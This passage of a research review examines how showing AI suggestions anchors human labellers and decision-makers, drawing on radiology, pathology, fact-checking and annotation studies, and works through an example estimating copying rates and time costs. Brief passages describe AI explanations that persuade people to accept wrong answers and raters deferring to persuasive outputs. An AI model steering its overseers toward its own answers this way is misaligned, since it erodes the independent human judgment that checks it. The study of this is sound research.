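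A sharper test uses the interface's rule for displaying flags, which marked a finding with a red triangle only if the AI's confidence was at least 60%. Findings just above and just below that threshold should look about equally likely on the X-ray, so a sudden jump in diagnoses there suggests that radiologists copied the flags. The estimated jump was 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the flags at once and 11 points for those who judged first (p < 0.01 for the difference). The second group changed very few diagnoses after seeing the flags, so most of its jump probably came from the X-rays themselves. The 13-point difference is therefore a better estimate of the flags' influence on the first group than the full 24 points.

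Judging first did not clearly slow radiologists down. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but times varied so much that the experiment could have missed a difference of more than a minute. The groups differed more clearly in satisfaction. Radiologists who judged first called the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group (p = 0.11), and rated its effect on their speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 (p = 0.05).

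This experiment is the closest of the three to experts teaching an AI. Eight of the radiologists had labelled X-rays for AI training, and their company used the same 60% threshold to help radiologists label new data. But the AI had already finished training, and at 94% accuracy it was better than either group (91% and 90%), so agreeing with it was usually right. The reduction in copying should carry over to a model that is still learning. Such a model gives worse advice, so the slight disadvantage in accuracy might well become an advantage.

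### When judging first does not help

People who commit to an answer may become attached to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record their own estimate, evidence and confidence before they see a model's output. The paper leaves open whether this would prevent harmful reliance or entrench a mistaken first answer. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, the radiologists changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, about 5% of the diagnoses on which they had disagreed with the AI. The researchers suggest that reopening a finished case takes effort, so people may have ignored good advice along with bad.

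Numerical estimates seem easier to shift. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathologists' independent estimates of tumour cell percentage with the estimates they gave with AI help. Its measure is the weight on advice:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{own estimate}}{\text{AI estimate} - \text{own estimate}}$$

People typically moved about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's, with an average weight of 0.51. Someone who moves from 40% to 50% after seeing an AI estimate of 60%, for example, has a weight of 0.5. People moved about halfway whether or not the AI's estimate was better than their own, and they moved further under time pressure. Judging before seeing the AI's answer may protect labels better than ratings, because a yes-or-no diagnosis has to change completely, while a percentage can move part of the way. This difference may not apply if the system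 trains on the first rating.

The AI's response to a person's first answer also matters. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people chose first, and the AI then explained why its choice was better than theirs. They relied on wrong suggestions about as much as people who saw an ordinary explanation from the start. The researchers suspect that an argument aimed at someone's own answer is especially persuasive. A learning agent that argued with its teacher this way could have the same effect.

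The effort of judging first can also affect later tasks. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) studied people producing data with AI help, which is closer to teaching than most decision support is. Writing their own response first did not protect the data from the AI's mistakes, and people relied on the AI more when they did not have to write first. The paper recommends requiring this step only when the AI does not show high confidence, which under uncertainty sampling would be nearly always.

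Forced reflection does not work in every field. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three designs for forcing reflection failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements of violence risk, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

### Reasons without the answer

*Human-AI Complementarity* tested partial explanations in fact-checking. When raters saw the AI's verdict along with its evidence and reasoning, they did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI got wrong (p < 0.001). When they saw only the evidence or the search results, they did slightly better than unaided raters, though not significantly. But when the AI was right, raters made the best use of it if they saw its verdict and reasoning together.

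That drawback should matter less in teaching, where the learner already has a judgment and the teacher's role is to give an independent one. But the raters had quotations to check, whereas the bars in the income experiment showed only the model's weights, which would give a teacher much less to verify.

Holding back part of an explanation can also make it harder to check. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which partial AI solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more. It also cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task alone. Progressive disclosure therefore calls for care, because the teacher may never open the step that would expose an error. None of these experiments revealed an explanation in steps or chose cases by how easy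 their explanations were to judge.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. As an alternative, it describes collecting labels from people and an AI separately and then combining them. This stops raters from copying the AI, but it doesn't suit active learning if the AI is the learner, because the combined label would include the prediction the learner was unsure about.

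### Checks in working annotation projects

Some annotation projects already ask for people's judgement first. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project with over 10,000 instances, annotators labelled a text before seeing a language model's output. Comparing the two revealed clues the annotators had missed, such as "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian. But no group saw the output first, so the project can't show how much anchoring this order avoided.

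*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) reports a check for anchoring in a hate speech project whose annotators normally saw hints from a model. The researchers had them label 500 new items without hints. Agreement between annotators, corrected for chance, was 0.57 without hints and 0.59 with them, and the researchers concluded that the hints had a negligible influence. However, this measure only compares annotators with each other. If they all move from one shared answer to the model's answer, their agreement stays the same. To detect copying, researchers have to compare the annotators' labels with the model's.

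### A worked comparison for a labelling team

Schroeder and colleagues used a separate group of unaided annotators as their control. A labelling team can instead build a control into its own queue to check whether its annotators copy suggested labels.

Suppose a team has 1,000 yes-or-no queries from a model that is still learning. For a random half, the software shows the model's answer immediately. For the other half, it asks for the annotator's own label before showing the model's answer. Every annotator gets both kinds in mixed order, so both halves involve the same people and the same stages of the model's training.

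In the judgement-first half, suppose the annotators' first labels match the model's answer on 250 of 500 queries, so the baseline agreement $g_0$ is 0.50. In the other half, 300 of 500 labels match, so $g$ is 0.60. Rearranging the earlier formula for agreement gives the copying rate:

$$w = \frac{g - g_0}{1 - g_0} = \frac{0.60 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.20$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 30%, and should be somewhat wider because each annotator gives many labels. The team doesn't need correct answers for this estimate, but would need some to find out whether people copy good predictions more often than bad ones. Mixing the two kinds of query may inflate the result if annotators rely on the model more after having to think for themselves, as people did in the data-writing study. Giving each kind to a different group of annotators would avoid this but require more people.

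To see what the extra time buys, suppose that the annotators are right 64% of the time on their own, the model is right on half of the queries, and people copy good and bad predictions equally. Suppose also that a query takes 20 seconds with the answer on screen and 30 seconds with judgement first:

| For 500 queries | Answer at once | Judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Model errors corrected (of 250) | 128 | 160 |
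| Correct predictions confirmed (of 250) | 178 | 160 |
| Correct labels in total | 306 | 320 |
| Time | 2 h 47 min | 4 h 10 min |

Annotators spent an extra 83 minutes and made 32 more corrections but 18 fewer confirmations, a net gain of 14 correct labels, or one for about every six extra minutes. In the same time, they could have answered 250 more queries with the model's answer on screen. Which use of the time is better depends on how much the learner gains from each label.

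Consider the queries on which the model's answer is "yes". With that answer on screen, 71% of labels will be "yes" if it is right and 49% if it is wrong. Independent labels separate the two possibilities more clearly, at 64% and 36%. The number of labels needed to tell two such percentages apart is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)/d^2$, where $d$ is the gap between them and $p$ is their average. By this measure, the learner needs 1.5 times as many labels when the answer is on screen. For a model that is right half the time, the general ratio is

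$$\frac{1+w}{1-w}$$

Judging first is worth the time if it takes less than this many times as long. The team in the example exactly breaks even, since judging first takes 30 seconds instead of 20. Judging first would clearly be better if it took hardly any longer, as may have been true of the radiologists. Adding a 30-second wait to each 20-second answer would be worthwhile only if it eliminated a copying rate of more than 43%. The team's estimate of copying runs from 8% to 30%, so its break-even ratio could be from about 1.2 to 1.9, and 1,000 queries may not be enough to settle a close decision.

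These figures assume that the learner trains on the first labels. In the judgement-first half, annotators disagree with the model on 250 queries and are right on 160. If they then changed 5% of those 250 labels without regard to which were right, as a rough parallel to the radiologists, they would replace about eight correct labels with wrong ones and fix four or five wrong ones. The team could have a second annotator check the dozen or so changed labels.
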